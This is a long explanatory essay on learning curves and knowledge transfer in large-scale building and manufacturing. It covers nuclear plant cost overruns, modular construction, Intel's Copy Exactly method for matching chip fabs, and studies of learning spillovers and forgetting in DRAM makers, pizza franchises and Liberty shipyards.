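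The evidence from housing that subcontracting slows learning is thin, although many people blame it because each firm works under its own contract and has little reason to help the next. British researchers found little or no improvement where crews kept changing, as they often did in finishing work. When an Israeli contractor built two identical buildings in succession, the structure took 17 percent fewer hours the second time and finishing only 2 percent fewer, but the subcontracted work also took 17 percent fewer. Incentives probably matter more than the number of firms. Dutch builders saw a clear effect of repetition only where workers shared in the gain, and a subcontractor who charges by the hour doesn't. Trades also depend on one another, so a fast crew gains nothing if it has to wait for the crew ahead.

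The clearest evidence on customization comes from 230 houses in the Netherlands. The builder planned them as one series in three sizes, with 126 houses of the first, then 48 and 56 of the others. Workers moved from one type to the next within minutes, but so many details differed that they needed a long time to get used to what had seemed to be the same job. The planned variety alone added about 1,000 florins to the labor cost of each house. An owner who allows "minor" changes to a standard plant can expect a similar penalty, even if the drawings look almost alike.

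### How American reactors became more expensive

American reactors were built under strict inspection and rules that changed during the work, two conditions about which housing offers little evidence. Van Doren reports in *Nuclear Power* that the United States built 107 plants from 1967 through 1978 and that costs more than doubled with each doubling of cumulative capacity. That is a learning rate below minus 100 percent, far worse than any in the survey of industries that Lapré cites.

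He was reviewing Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, who looked for the causes by breaking costs into their components. The approach is easiest to follow for a single concrete structure. In simplified form, its cost is:

C = V × (p + w/r)

V is the volume of material, p its price per unit, w the hourly wage and r the amount of material one worker puts in place per hour, which Eash-Gates and colleagues call the deployment rate. If labor is half the original cost, and thicker walls raise V by 20 percent while r falls by half, the cost rises by 80 percent. Thicker walls alone would have raised it by 20 percent, and slower work alone by 50 percent. The other 10 percentage points come from doing slower work on more material, and the analyst has to divide them between the two causes.

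Indirect costs accounted for 72 percent of the cost increase recorded between 1976 and 1987. These are expenses that don't become a physical part of the plant, such as home-office engineering and site supervision. The containment building, the heavy shell around the reactor, more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017. Safety rules explained only part of that rise, and falling deployment rates were another important cause. At recent plants, labor productivity was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected.

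When a job drags on, the owner keeps paying supervisors, engineers and the rent on site offices, even if the amount of building work stays the same. The Czech flats showed the opposite effect, with overhead falling faster than labor when repetition shortened a job.

This kind of analysis shows where costs rose but doesn't fully explain why. If a crew stands idle while an inspector checks a weld, or tears out a wall because a rule has changed, the lost hours appear as low productivity and the extra drawings appear as engineering. Regulation may therefore have caused more of the increase than the cost of thicker walls alone. Poor management may also have caused more of it, and the cost records don't show how much each contributed.

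Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that later plants of a design cost more than the first. Whatever crews learned was too little to outweigh everything else that changed between plants. The later plants were built when rules were stricter and productivity was lower, so the comparison doesn't show that repetition itself raised costs. National differences also matter, as the reactor fleets of France and China had different histories.

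### Unit size and complexity

Reactors are an extreme case, so it helps to compare many energy technologies, as two studies did in 2020. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, found that technologies with small, cheap units tended to spread faster and have higher learning rates than those with large ones. Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan, in *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies*, also found that learning rates tend to decline as unit size increases.

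Building sites learn more slowly partly because they produce fewer units. Doubling installed capacity from one gigawatt to two takes one more large reactor or about 2.5 million 400-watt solar panels. Panel makers therefore have far more chances to notice and correct faults before capacity doubles.

Malhotra and Schmidt, in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, put less weight on size. They sort technologies by how complex the design is and how much each unit must be adapted to its user or place. A solar panel is simple and the same everywhere, while a nuclear plant is complex and must be adapted to its site. On this view, an owner could raise the learning rate of a large plant by simplifying it and refusing changes, without making it smaller. McNerney's model of linked components also supports this view.

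The comparisons can't show which explanation is right, because small products are usually also simple, standardized and made indoors by a permanent workforce, while large plants are usually none of these. There are few examples of small products that crews assemble outdoors to a new design each time, or of gigawatt plants made on a production line. Building a large plant from factory-made pieces comes closest to a practical test.

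### Moving the work into a factory

In modular construction, a factory makes sections of a plant complete with pipes, cables and supports, and crews on site join them together. The factory keeps the same workers and tools from one job to the next, and rain doesn't interrupt its work. Site and factory crews can also work at the same time, which may save more time than learning does. Data-center operators already buy power and cooling equipment as prefabricated modules.

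The postwar housing figures give the idea some support. In the French towers, placing prefabricated panels took about 125 percent more labor on the first storey than on the sixth, compared with 30 to 40 percent more for making molds and pouring concrete, so crews improved much more at assembly. But a steep fall in labor can simply reflect a slow start. On one English site, where a contractor built both traditional brick houses and a newer type, hours for the newer type fell faster but never dropped below those for brick. The UN Economic Commission for Europe also warned that builders can lose money on special equipment if the series is shorter than planned.

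Factory workers also learn only from what they repeat. If a plant consists of 200 different modules, the factory makes each one once per plant, which gives its workers no more practice than they would have had on site. They will still get better at welding and fitting in general, but the full benefit requires the designer to use the same few modules many times, even where a custom shape would suit the building better.

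Roads, bridges and cranes limit the size of a factory-built module, and it needs extra steel only to survive lifting and travel. Modules also have to fit together on site. If ten stand in a row and each is 3 millimeters too long, the far end of the last one is 30 millimeters out of place, and its pipes no longer meet those in the next room. A crew building on site can measure the gap and cut a pipe to fit, but a factory has to work to tighter tolerances from the start.

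Modules also need a final design much earlier, because a factory needs complete drawings before it starts, which may be a year or more before the site needs the module. A late change means cutting into finished work. This is a serious risk for a first plant, because builders may start with an unfinished design, as EDF did at Flamanville 3. The risk should be much smaller for the fifth copy of a settled design, so modules suit repeat plants better than first ones.

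Westinghouse designed the AP1000 reactor around large modules, which American builders first tried at Vogtle and at the V. C. Summer plant in South Carolina. A factory in Lake Charles, Louisiana, made structural sections for both plants, but it had problems with quality and paperwork and delivered many sections late. In 2013 the owner of V. C. Summer postponed the start of the plant's first AP1000 because of the late sections. Crews at the site could do little to catch up, because much of the remaining work depended on sections that were still in Louisiana.

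## Intel's Copy Exactly

Westinghouse used modules to shorten work on site. Intel's Copy Exactly method addresses a later stage, when a chip factory, or fab, is finished but still produces many defective chips. A fab makes many chips at once on silicon discs called wafers. Each wafer passes through a long series of machines that deposit thin layers, print patterns and etch parts of the layers away. The sequence and settings of these steps form the process recipe, which engineers work out in a development fab before they hand it to a factory. Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, point out that many high-tech products are on sale for less than a year, so companies start volume production before they understand the recipe well. A few months of poor yield can then use up much of a product's life.

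In the mid-1980s Intel was losing to Japanese chip makers, which produced in volume at lower cost and higher quality. Craig Barrett, who later ran Intel's manufacturing and became its chairman, describes this period in Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009). Intel sent planeloads of staff to tour Japanese plants, then trained the whole company in statistical process control. Its own six or so large plants nominally ran the same technology, but each manager had chosen different machines and recipes, so moving a product from one plant to another was nearly impossible.

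Barrett called 21 senior managers to a meeting and told them that all the plants would use the same equipment and recipe from then on. When one asked whether they could vote on it, Barrett agreed but said he had 22 votes.

### Every factory learned alone

*Preface* (Chao, 1998) introduces an issue of Intel's technical journal in which the company's engineers explained the method and the failures that led to it. They labeled each generation of process by the width of its finest features, in microns (thousandths of a millimeter). At 1.5 microns, a small group of experts could move a process to a new factory and improve it along the way. They might buy newer machines, change suppliers or even switch to a larger wafer. The process had few enough variables that they could usually trace the cause of any problem.

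At 1.0 micron this became harder. The first production fab was new, and its yield roughly matched the development line's. Late in the second year the two yields diverged, because the development engineers worked on yield while the factory concentrated on volume. Two more fabs, which already ran other processes, adapted the new process to their own machines and habits. Task forces needed several months to raise these fabs' yields, and by then the first fab's yield had improved further, so each factory was in effect learning the same process separately.

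At 0.8 micron, a chip reliability problem delayed a new factory and a new product by three months, and it took about a year to get equal yields. In the issue Chao edited, Mike Splinter, then head of Intel's manufacturing, recalls that yield dropped so predictably after every transfer that staff called the shape of the graph the "Intel U". In *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, Gasser (1998), also writing for Intel, blamed "uncontrolled engineering innovation" for limiting output at 1.0 micron.

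The changes did so much harm because engineers no longer knew which details mattered. As features shrank, air pressure and the temperature of the rinsing water began to affect the chips. In one case, the length of an electrode's cooling hose had a catastrophic effect. An engineer who fits a shorter hose has no reason to report it as a process change, and nobody investigating a fall in yield months later would think to check it.

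### What Intel copies, and how

Under Copy Exactly, which Terwiesch and Xu date to about 1991, engineers must copy everything that might affect the process, or how people run it, down to the finest detail. They may depart from this only if an exact copy is physically impossible or if a change would bring an overwhelming competitive benefit. In Europe, for example, the electricity supply has a different voltage and frequency.

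Under Copy Exactly, a new fab buys the same model of each machine that the development fab uses, with the same circuit-board revisions and software, and fitters connect it with pipes of the same diameter and the same number of bends. Intel treats the first machine of each type in a new fab as a process change that needs approval like any other. Engineers audit the machine and record each difference from the original on an equipment difference form, along with its risk and the plan for correcting it. Managers then review the form.

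Next, engineers compare the two fabs at four levels and apply a formal statistical test at each.

| Level | What has to match | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inputs | Energy and materials reaching the wafer | Gas flow, temperature, pressure, radio-frequency power |
| Process steps | The result of each step | Thickness, resistance and composition of a film |
| Modules | Groups of steps, checked on test structures | Small capacitors, winding metal tracks |
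| Product | The finished chips | Their measured characteristics |

Before Copy Exactly, most companies were satisfied if the finished chips matched. Under Copy Exactly, engineers move to the next level only after the previous one has passed. If a test fails, they must find the cause. If they can't, they go back to the earlier levels to look for an input they overlooked.

Engineers must never compensate for a mismatch by changing another setting. Suppose a film comes out slightly thin because the gas flow is low. An engineer could correct the thickness by leaving the wafer in the chamber a little longer, but the extra time at high temperature might alter a layer underneath that nobody measures. The wafer would pass the thickness test, but the new fab would now differ from the old one in both gas flow and processing time, instead of gas flow alone.

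Production engineers can still pursue improvements, but all sites must adopt each change at the same time. Intel's change-control system begins before the transfer, and each approved change goes into the development and production lines within a week or on an agreed schedule. Engineers from both fabs inspect both lines during the transfer and for some time afterwards, and write a plan to correct each difference they find. The two sites use the same instructions and training documents.

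Intel expected its engineers to resist, because engineers earn promotion through improvements and learn at school that copying is cheating. It therefore gave them a list of answers to likely objections. For example, engineers might ask whether a different pump with fewer bends in its vacuum line would be acceptable if the pressure was the same. Intel's answer was no, because two arrangements that give the same pressure in normal running might behave differently at start-up or as the parts age.

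Intel's engineers excluded the development of new processes from the method, because that work needs freedom to experiment. Once a factory runs smoothly at high volume, its staff may lead improvements, testing a new approach at one site before the others adopt it. The factories then have to stay matched, but they need not be identical at every moment.

### What the results are worth

Intel built two new fabs for the 0.5-micron generation and said both matched the yield of the parent line. All three lines then improved together. At 0.25 micron, Intel described equal yield from the first test wafer as routine. By then it had extended copying to almost every aspect of its fabs, and joint teams from the sites managed the technology.

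A fault at 0.5 micron shows how exact copying makes problems easier to trace. Engineers found a subtle defect in the fine metal lines that connect parts of a chip. Since nearly everything else was the same, they only had to check the recorded exceptions and look for copying mistakes. This left two possible causes, and within a week an experiment on test wafers traced the defect to a mistyped entry in a recipe. Intel estimated that the search would have taken many weeks after a traditional transfer. Two possible causes with two settings each give four combinations to test, while ten give 1,024. Engineers can avoid testing every combination, but a shorter list of differences still saves a lot of work.

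A fab that matches another can also take over its products. Many large customers insisted on testing chips from a new plant before accepting them, and Intel found that copying removed much of the delay this caused. In TechInsights' *Craig Barrett*, a summary of an interview, Barrett describes the copied fabs as a "virtual second source". Chip buyers like two suppliers for an important part, and Intel could offer them two of its own factories instead.

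All of these results come from Intel, and none has a control group. Intel compared later generations with earlier ones, and by then it had also trained its staff in statistical methods. The two successful fabs at 0.5 micron were new, whereas the fabs that lagged furthest behind at 1.0 micron were existing factories that had to fit a new process around old ones. The one new fab in the 1.0-micron comparison had started well without Copy Exactly. But a new factory had trouble at 0.8 micron, so the difference between old and new fabs can't fully explain the results.

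Independent research supports the reasoning behind Copy Exactly more than the size of its benefit. In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hatch and Mowery explain that some of what engineers learn during development applies only to the fab where they learned it, so a company effectively loses that knowledge when it moves the process. They single out duplicate equipment, a dedicated development fab and a short distance between development and manufacturing as factors that affect a transfer. Duplicate equipment is only one part of Copy Exactly, so their study does not test the whole method. In *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (2001) conclude that introducing a new process successfully depends on replicating complex routines within a company, which fits Intel's insistence on copying procedures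 as well as machines.

Intel's evidence also concerns yield and ramp-up, not how long a fab takes to build. The company claimed record time for its transfers, but its account has no construction times for the buildings. Reusing the layout presumably saved some design work, but a pipefitter who has to reproduce every bend of an earlier installation may well work more slowly than one who can take the shortest route.

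### The cost of copying

Copy Exactly takes away some of engineers' freedom to improve the process. Under the change rules, a factory can't adopt a better setting until the development fab and the other sites are ready for it, and the development engineers also need the factories' agreement. Barrett said in a Stanford eCorner talk that the system "drives a lot of our people nuts", because they think they should be free to adjust the process at their own plant. The best settings may in fact differ slightly between sites, in which case a common recipe loses the gain from tuning each site separately.

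Copy Exactly also delays the use of suppliers' improvements. A production fab must have the same machines on which engineers developed the process, so it may buy older models after their makers have improved them. Terwiesch and Xu quote a marketing director at an equipment vendor who said in 2000 that Intel used "some of the oldest equipment in the business" for this reason. Intel accepted improvements from suppliers, but only after these had gone into the development line. Plexus' *Bring semiconductor capital equipment to market* describes the same delay for machines' software updates, which must wait until the customer's approval team has vetted them. Plexus sells services to equipment makers and has an interest in the problem, but the delay follows directly from Intel's rules.

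An exact copy also reproduces the original's flaws. In the 0.5-micron transfer, engineers found the known weaknesses of the process at both the old and the new site. This made diagnosis easier, because a fault that appears everywhere must come from the recipe. But every factory can also produce the same flawed chips at once, while a fab with different machines might have avoided the problem. A copy also can't have a better yield than the recipe allows. Terwiesch and Xu mention that Intel had trouble raising the yield of its 0.18-micron Pentium, some years after it had adopted Copy Exactly, and that its rival AMD gained market share at the time.

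Intel's engineers warned in 1998 against spending money to match things that have no effect on the process. But Barrett said in 2009 that every Intel factory had the same paint and the same tiles. Paint in a clean room could conceivably shed particles. A rule this broad saves people from having to decide whether such details matter, but some of what they copy will be useless.

The economist David Mowery made a more basic criticism at a US National Research Council workshop, reported in *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002). He called the method a remarkable example of "pre-scientific problem solving". A company that fully understood its process would know which pipe lengths matter and could ignore the rest. He compared chip making with the chemical industry of the 1940s and 1950s, where companies worked out processes slowly in pilot plants until computers could simulate the reactions.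 His description is fair, but it gives chip makers little reason to stop copying before they have that understanding. It implies that exact copying should lose some of its value as engineers learn to predict what a change will do.

### When to freeze a process and when to change it

Terwiesch and Xu turned this trade-off into a mathematical model. In it, a factory has a stock of knowledge K about its current recipe, which determines its yield. It also has a running total R of the changes it has made to the recipe, which determines what it costs to make a unit, good or bad. With letters chosen here for simplicity, the two quantities change over time as follows:

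dK/dt = α × u − β × v

dR/dt = v

Here u is the effort that the factory puts into learning the current recipe and v is the rate at which it changes the recipe. α measures how easy the process is to learn, and β how much existing knowledge each change makes obsolete. The cost of a unit that works is:

cost per good unit = c(R) / y(K)

The unit cost c falls as the recipe improves, and the yield y rises toward 100 percent as knowledge K grows. Learning and changing the recipe both lower the cost of a good unit, but changing the recipe also reduces K for a while.

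Suppose a chip costs 100 dollars to make and half the chips work, so each good one costs 200 dollars. A new machine lowers the cost of making a chip to 95 dollars, but yield drops to 45 percent while the staff get used to it. A good chip now costs 211 dollars, and the cost falls to 190 dollars only when yield returns to 50 percent. If yield had started at 90 percent, the same loss of knowledge might have lowered it by only two percentage points, because yield responds less to knowledge as it nears its limit. The cost of a good chip would then have fallen at once, from 111 dollars to 108.

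The company in the model chooses its output, its learning effort and how fast it changes its recipe to earn the most profit over the life of the product. The main result is that a factory should change its recipe only when its knowledge is above a threshold, which rises with the amount of change it has already made. A factory that starts below the threshold should freeze the recipe and put its effort into learning. Delaying a change can be the most profitable choice even if the change itself costs nothing.

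In most earlier models, the best plan was to make the most change at the start and less later. In Terwiesch and Xu's basic numerical example, the best rate of change instead rises for three periods and then falls to zero by the end of the product's life. When they lower the starting knowledge, the best plan begins with two periods of no change, which corresponds to Copy Exactly.

In further calculations, the case for a freeze is also stronger when the process is hard to learn, small changes do a lot of damage, product life is short, or demand climbs steeply to a high peak. Shorter product lives strengthen the case for Copy Exactly in the model because early sales then make up more of the total, so a temporary fall in yield costs more. Some suppliers and industry observers had argued that shorter product lives made Copy Exactly obsolete. The argument from short product life does not apply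 to a power station, which sells the same product for decades.

The result is different for a pilot plant that sells nothing, where only the state of the process at handover matters. The best policy there is to learn and change at a steady pace throughout. This agrees with Intel's decision not to use Copy Exactly in process development.

Terwiesch and Xu's model explains why a freeze can be sensible but doesn't measure how much Intel gained from one. They assumed that change destroys useful knowledge, and illustrated the point with Intel's yield curves from before and after the company adopted Copy Exactly. The Intel Foundation supported part of their work. The model covers only one factory, so it leaves out what several matched factories gain from sharing solutions and moving products between them. Terwiesch and Xu expected a model with several plants to give further reasons to copy.

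### Ten nanometers and after

Intel's next well-known failure was its 10-nanometer process. In 2018, TOP500's *Intel on defensive again regarding chip manufacturing plans* reported that Intel expected products for the 2019 holiday season, about three years later than it had first planned. Ann Kelleher, then head of process development, told Cutress (2022), in *AnandTech Interview with Dr. Ann Kelleher*, that Intel had tried to shrink the features very aggressively before extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print finer patterns, were ready. The structure of the process then left no way to add the machines when they became ready. On her account, the failure came from development, where Copy Exactly was never supposed to apply, rather than from a culture of copying.

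Kelleher's remedies also concerned development. Her teams prepared fallback plans and designed later processes so that they could add a new machine when it became available. They set out to learn more from equipment and material suppliers instead of working everything out themselves. She kept the principle of matching and said her organization felt responsible for a new process until all the factories were "completely matched".

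Most of Intel's competitors knew about Copy Exactly by 2004 but preferred to change their processes much more during ramp-up, according to Terwiesch and Xu. Mowery had observed that foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, upgraded their processes in smaller and more frequent steps. TSMC, the largest foundry, now also has to match factories in Taiwan and Arizona. Wccftech's *Former TSMC Executive Shares Company’s Secret Efforts To Beat Intel* reports that Shang-Yi Chiang, once TSMC's head of research, regarded copying as Intel's most important principle and thought it worked well for the company. Nenni's *How TSMC Beat Intel* notes that the remarks come from an oral history at the Computer History Museum.

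A former director of a TSMC fab was harsher. In an article that a user posted on the industry forum SemiWiki, he claims that Intel has to perfect a process before the transfer because its factories only know how to copy. TSMC's engineers, he says, keep improving everything from the machines to the building systems, and can halve the cost of a unit after mass production starts. This is an unnamed rival's opinion, and costs fall in any fab as yield rises, so the halving doesn't show that TSMC's way is better. Intel's factories also make improvements after a transfer, so the difference may be how much a single site can do without asking the others.

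Intel still broadly follows the method. In September 2025 its website described new processes as "transferred identically" from a central development fab to each factory, after which the sites work together on improvements. Intel's 18A process, the first to combine a new type of transistor with power lines on the back of the wafer, followed this route. Late in 2025 an Intel representative said that most or all of that year's wafers for Panther Lake, the first 18A processor, came from Oregon, and that Arizona would follow in the first quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware inferred in *The panther stalks* that Intel wanted to raise the yield on its development line before transferring the process.

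By 2026 the two sites together made about 30,000 wafers a month, according to TechSpot's *Intel troubled 18A chip process finally running smoothly*, and Intel had said yield was improving by about 7 percent a month. The yield figure is for the process as a whole, so it can't show whether Arizona matched Oregon. Intel (2026) announced in June that an improved version, 18A-P, had entered risk production, a low-volume trial on ordinary production lines. The trial is running in both Oregon and Arizona, which would fit with Intel still wanting changes to reach all its sites together.

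Even an exact copy of a fab takes a long time to build. *Intel's Leading-Edge Buildout*, published by Moor Insights & Strategy, which counts Intel among its clients, argues that a company can't simply copy and paste a modern fab, because it can standardize what goes inside only up to a point. A chip maker that orders an advanced EUV machine can expect to wait 18 to 24 months for delivery, and engineers must then install and test it. Chip makers also compete with data-center developers for the same construction firms and specialized crews. An owner who insists on an exact copy is less able to avoid these delays, because they can't substitute a different machine that is in stock.

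## How know-how passes between sites, and how it is lost

Intel adopted Copy Exactly because know-how was not passing reliably between its fabs. Measuring how much know-how normally passes between sites, and how much a site later loses, requires good records on many similar units. There are rarely enough similar large plants for this, so most of the evidence comes from pizza stores, memory chips, wartime cargo ships and airliners.

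### Separating one site's experience from another's

Studies of transfer keep Wright's formula but replace the number of units built with a stock of experience, which can come from several places. The details vary, but a general version for the cost of a unit at one site is:

cost = A × E^(−b)

E = K(own) + θ × K(sister) + φ × K(rival)

A covers the site's permanent advantages and drawbacks, such as its location, and b sets the learning rate as before. θ measures how much the site learns from a unit made at a sister site, relative to one it made itself, and φ measures the same for a rival's unit. At 1, the site learns as much from the other unit as from its own, and at 0 it learns nothing from it. Each K is a total of past output that can fade as in Bongers's model of fighter aircraft, where a share λ survives from one period to the next. If λ is 1, K is cumulative output.

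In the earlier plant example, the first plant takes 36 months and the learning rate is 10 percent. Suppose a company builds its first plant of a design after another company has finished eight. Construction takes 36 months if no experience passes between the companies and 25.8 months if all of it does. If each of the other company's plants counts as 0.3 of one of its own, construction takes 29.9 months. Passing on 30 percent of the experience achieves 60 percent of the possible saving because the earliest experience shortens construction the most.

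Researchers can estimate these numbers only if the sites have different histories. If ten stores open on the same day and sell the same number of pizzas every week, they gain experience at the same rate, and researchers can't tell whose experience lowered costs. Forgetting can be detected only when output slows or stops. If every store buys a better oven in the same month, the effect will look like transfer between stores unless the analyst accounts for changes that affect all stores at once.

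### What chip makers learn from rivals

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated the discounts for DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers. They had quarterly shipments from 1974 to 1992 for 32 firms and seven generations of chip, but no figures on what any firm spent. They therefore inferred each firm's cost from the market price and the firm's share of sales:

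cost = price × (1 − share/1.8)

The 1.8 comes from earlier research and is an estimate of how strongly demand responds to price. All firms sell at about the same price, so in this model a firm with a larger share must have lower costs. If a chip sells for 10 dollars, a firm with 18 percent of the market has a cost of 9 dollars, after subtracting the future savings it expects from the experience of making one more chip.

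Costs fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of experience. A chip made by a rival added 0.28 times as much to a firm's experience as one of its own if the rival was in the same country, and 0.32 times as much if the rival was abroad, a difference too small to matter. A firm learned about three times as much from each chip it made as from each chip a rival made. But the rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as any single firm, so a typical firm gained more experience in total from its rivals' output than from its own.

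Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found much the same for EPROMs, another type of memory chip. Firms learned mostly from their own output but also significantly from rivals, and a rival's nationality made little difference.

The ratio of three to one is less certain than the agreement suggests. In this model, a firm that wins market share through better salesmen looks the same as one that has lowered its costs. Irwin and Klenow first used a method that allows for firms' expectations about the future, but its results were very imprecise. For one generation, a domestic rival's chip appeared to add more to a firm's learning than two of the firm's own, with a standard error larger than the estimate. Their more precise figures come from a simpler version, which they acknowledge may overstate how much firms learn from one another.

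### Same owner, same town

The chip data cover firms, not individual factories, so they can't show what passes between two sites of one company. Data from franchise chains can, because some owners have several stores and others have one. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania weekly for a year and a half. The stores were all part of one chain but were owned by ten franchisees, local owners who pay to use the chain's brand and methods.

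The cost of a pizza fell as stores gained experience, but stores benefited from one another's experience only if they had the same owner. All of them had the same franchisor and were in the same region, so sharing a brand and being close together were not enough to spread what was learned in each store. The franchisor's manual presumably gave them all a similar start, but owners who later found improvements, such as a quicker way to prepare orders, had reason to share them only among their own stores.

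A common owner may not be enough for know-how to pass between sites either. *Franchising, Ownership, and Experience*, a study of pizza restaurant failures in Texas, found that a restaurant was more likely to survive if its owner had already run others nearby. Experience gained far away didn't help. Lapré reports a similar result from American hotels, where chains in a limited region benefited more from their own experience than national chains did.

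The pizza studies suggest that know-how spreads best between sites that share both an owner and a region, but they measured different things. The Pennsylvania study measured the cost of making a pizza, and the Texas study measured whether a restaurant stayed open, which also depends on knowing local customers. For a power station, local knowledge concerns ground, contractors and permits rather than customers' tastes, but it could lose just as much of its value with distance.

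### How fast know-how fades

The best-known estimates of forgetting come from Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that American yards built in the Second World War. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Argote, Beckman and Epple estimated that a yard kept about 75 percent of its experience from one month to the next. At that rate, a yard that stopped for a year would have 3 percent left. With a learning rate of 20 percent, its next ship would take about three times as much labor as its last.

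They also found that yards which started later were more productive from the beginning, but that once a yard was in production, it gained nothing further from the others. For a builder of standard plants, this would mean that a new site can benefit from earlier ones at the start but shouldn't count on continuing to learn from other sites afterwards.

Later work has cast doubt on the earlier estimates of learning and forgetting. For *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), Thompson used wartime records in the US National Archives and added data on the yards' equipment. The estimated learning rate changed when he included this investment, and some of the productivity gain had come at the expense of the ships' quality. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), he re-estimated forgetting with richer data and allowed for changes in the types of ship each yard built.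 Such changes can look like forgetting, because a yard that moves its best crews to a different type of ship will need more hours for its next Liberty even if it has forgotten nothing. The new forgetting rates were much lower than the earlier ones and may have been zero.

In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Benkard studied Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner. When Lockheed cut production in the 1970s, each plane took more labor to build, which cannot happen under Wright's formula. Benkard's estimates imply that the company lost about 39 percent of its experience each year, which is fast but far slower than the original figure for the ships.

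A slow period can also raise costs even if workers forget nothing. Suppose a yard has 800 production workers and 200 supervisors and maintenance staff, and builds ten ships a year. If orders fall by half, it can lay off 400 production workers but may keep all 200 supervisors and maintenance staff. Labor per ship then rises by 20 percent. An analyst who assumed a learning rate of 20 percent and overlooked the fixed staff would conclude that the yard had lost 43 percent of its experience.

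The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes a broader objection of this kind by Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski. They argue that researchers have overstated forgetting, and that simpler explanations account for the falls in productivity when researchers use a more complete model of production and more detailed data. The pizza stores remain a case of rapid forgetting, but fast-food staff change jobs often, and little of their experience is built into machines or recorded in drawings.

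Organizations lose know-how when staff leave, and also when the skills of those who stay fade. In *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, Brachet and David (2011) used records of ambulance companies and their workers to separate these two effects, and found that fading skills made a sizable contribution to forgetting. If this also holds for plant builders, welders kept on the payroll between projects will still lose some of their skill unless they have welding to do.

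A change of product can make experience useless even if everyone remembers it. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of DRAM significantly helped a firm with the next in only two of seven cases, while Gruber found such gains throughout the EPROM generations. How much experience carries over varies even between these two kinds of memory chip, so an owner planning a new version of a standard plant should not assume that all the experience from the old series will carry over.

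### Copy first or adapt first

To pass know-how to a new site, an owner has to decide how much of the old site to reproduce. In *Replication as Strategy*, Winter and Szulanski (2001) studied how chains grow by opening many similar outlets. They argue for copying a working example as closely as possible and adapting it only later. In their view, nobody fully understands why a successful outlet works, including the people who run it, so a manager who changes a detail may unknowingly remove something important. While the original is still running, staff at the new site can also compare the two when something goes wrong, but they learn little from the comparison if the sites differ in many ways. Intel's engineers also concluded that new chip factories should copy working ones as closely as possible.

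In *Presumptive Adaptation and the Effectiveness of Knowledge Transfer* (2006), Szulanski and Jensen studied an American franchise chain that had expanded to Israel. The network grew slowly while the local partner adapted the format to the country, then rapidly after the partner switched to copying the American original closely. This is a before-and-after comparison within one country, though, and the partner had several more years of experience by the time it switched.

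*Reproducing Knowledge* (Winter, Szulanski, Ringov and Jensen, 2012) examined many outlets of one American chain and found that those which added products or services outside the standard format were more likely to fail. This is better evidence because it covers many more cases. Still, a shop that is losing money has a reason to try selling something else, so some of the non-standard products may have been a result of trouble rather than its cause.

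One reason to adapt is that some of what makes a site work is local. Owners of the Texas restaurants and the regional hotel chains, for example, gained most from experience nearby. Irwin and Klenow cite Kimura, who studied the Japanese chip industry and held that experience transfers only partly between plants because yields often depend on conditions at each plant. Variety may also help people learn. Lapré describes an experiment in which people learned faster from related tasks than from repeating a single task or switching between unrelated ones.

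None of this evidence shows that changing a design before the new site is working is a good idea. The Texas study found that local experience was valuable, but this could be because experienced owners adapted more, or simply because they hired better managers and chose better locations. The experiment on variety concerns how fast people learn, and a plant owner may care more about avoiding a bad first year.

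The theory that copying works can't be tested if its advocates count every disappointing copy as an inexact one. At a tire cord maker, one factory ran a production line as a learning laboratory, with good results, and management set up similar lines in the company's other plants. Lapré reports that these fell short of expectations because the other plants, unlike the first, lacked support from their own managers and a team with enough different expertise to solve problems that crossed departments. Advocates could answer that the company didn't copy closely enough. The theory becomes testable only when a company lists in advance what it will copy, as Intel does with its equipment audits.

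For a plant, the two positions conflict less than for a shop. An owner can copy the process and equipment strictly, adapt only what the site requires, and consider improvements once the new plant performs as well as the old one. The franchise studies measured the growth and survival of shops, so they support this order of work only by analogy.

### Documents, people, machines and a reference site

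Documents are easy to send between sites but omit much of what matters. Among 16 hospitals that adopted a new type of heart surgery, the speed of learning varied more for the parts of the work that depended on unwritten skill than for those that staff could write down. Documents can also do harm when nobody has tried their contents in practice. At the tire-cord factory, projects that produced both an explanation and a working procedure sped up waste reduction, while those that produced an explanation without a tested procedure slowed it down. The latter often came from the company's central research department. A drawing office that sends improvements to a site without trying them first runs the same risk.

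Many problems are never documented. In a study of nurses that Lapré describes, staff dealt with 92 percent of 120 observed problems without looking for an underlying cause. A construction crew does the same when it cuts a pipe to fit without reporting the problem, and the next crew then receives the same uncorrected drawing.

People carry know-how that documents leave out, but the evidence that moving individual employees spreads it is weaker than one might expect. Silicon Valley engineers change employers often, and many observers believed that this spread know-how among American firms. Japanese engineers moved less, but the state-owned telephone company NTT passed chip designs and production methods to several firms at little cost. If either channel had been very important, firms should have learned more from rivals at home than from rivals abroad, but Irwin and Klenow found no such difference.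 Nor did firms seem to learn more from joint-venture partners than from unrelated rivals, although those estimates were imprecise. Their method could have missed a one-off transfer of designs, because it separates a firm's starting advantage from what the firm learns through others' output. A possible explanation is that all the firms bought from the same equipment makers, which would have built lessons from one customer into machines for the next.

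Sending an experienced crew to the next site intact may work better than spreading its members across five. Lapré cites studies of health care and software development in which teams got better results the longer their members had worked together, in addition to the benefit of the organization's total experience. Members of a stable team know who is best at each task and trust one another.

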